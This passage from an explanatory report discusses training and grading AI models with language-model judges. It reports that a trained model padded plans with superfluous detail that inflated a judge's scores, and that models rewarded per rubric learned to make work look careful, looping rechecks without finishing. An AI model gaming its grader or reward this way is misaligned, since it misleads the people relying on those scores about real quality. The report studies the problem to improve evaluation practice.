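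Both judges' scores rose at first. After about step 120, the frozen copy's scores kept rising while Claude's began to diverge. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the researchers suspect inflated the weaker judge's scores. The frozen copy also rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude rated them as less and less efficient. The researchers used the model from step 100 for their main results.

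Twenty-five experts then compared plans from that model and the original for 100 research goals in machine learning.

| Question | Experts who preferred the trained model |
|---|---|
| Which plan would be more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is more thorough and robust? | 72.5% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which has less unnecessary complexity? | 36.4% |

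Training on the judge's scores therefore improved the plans by the experts' standards, but it also added the needless complexity that Claude had noticed. The evidence about what happened after step 120 is weaker, because no experts graded those later plans and Claude had often disagreed with the experts about which of two plans was better. Averages over many plans can still be informative when individual judgments are unreliable, and the superfluous detail supports Claude's account, but expert grades from several stages of training would have settled the question.

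The size of the improvement also depended on the grader. Experts judged that the original plans met 73.8% of the rubric criteria and the trained model's plans met 79.8%, a relative gain of 8%. Language-model judges found relative gains of 12–22% across machine learning, medicine and other fields. Some of this gap may arise because the language-model judges were stricter, and the same rise in points is a larger percentage of a lower starting score.

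In a related test graded by Claude, training raised a smaller model's score from 12.0% to 29.7%. Reference solutions taken from published papers scored 24.1%. Another language model had written these solutions as summaries and left out many important details, so the smaller model's higher score doesn't mean that its plans were better than the scientists' work.

Mathematics problems have known answers, so they allow a firmer check. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, assessed every reasoning step in about 1,000 solutions by a small model. Half of the solutions with a correct final answer contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of all steps in these solutions were wrong. A training method that gives one score to the whole solution would reward those wrong steps. It would also penalise the correct steps in solutions with a wrong final answer,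 where 49.9% of steps were correct.

Even with a rubric, models trained under an earlier method that combines all rubric marks into one score learned to make their work look careful. The score rewarded visible checking whether or not it improved the answer. In 48.1% of attempts at problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the models repeatedly rewrote and rechecked their steps, often without ever finishing.

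Xie and colleagues instead had a judge assign each rubric mark to a particular step, and kept those marks apart from the score for the final answer:

training signal for a step = (c − average c) / (standard deviation of c) + rubric bonus for that step

Here c is the attempt's score, which depends mostly on whether the final answer is correct, and the average and standard deviation are calculated over all attempts at the same problem. The share of attempts that looped fell to 26.5%, and for the smaller of two models, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 3.57 points higher than with the earlier method. Xie and colleagues claim that gaming the rubric can no longer improve an attempt's overall signal. That seems too strong, because the bonus is still part of the signal and more than a quarter of attempts still looped.

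The method relies on an answer key to keep training tied to correctness. A synthesis plan usually has no answer key, so the judge's score may be the only training signal. If a model is trained this way, a high score from the same judge is poor evidence that its plans would work.

### What a report needs to state

Readers can interpret a published score for a tool-using model only if the report includes these facts:

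- The versions of the model and its tools, the number of attempts at each task, and whether success means passing once or every time.
- Who wrote the tasks, rubrics and reference answers, and whether they removed tasks because of how particular models had scored.
- Who or what graded, with which instructions, and whether the grader saw the trace and a reference answer or only the final text.
- How often the grader agreed with experts on these tasks, and how often the experts agreed with each other.
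- The false accept and false reject rates for each system, including separate rates with and without tools, and the number of expert grades behind them.
- Whether the developer trained the model on scores from this judge or a closely related one.
- How many failed answers someone re-examined, and how many of those failures were due to the tools, the task or the grader.
- For a safety threshold, the decision rule, when the developer set it, and how much worse the developer considers a miss than a false alarm.
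- What evidence the developer withheld, and whether the conclusion depends on it. METR's assessment of Anthropic has a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.
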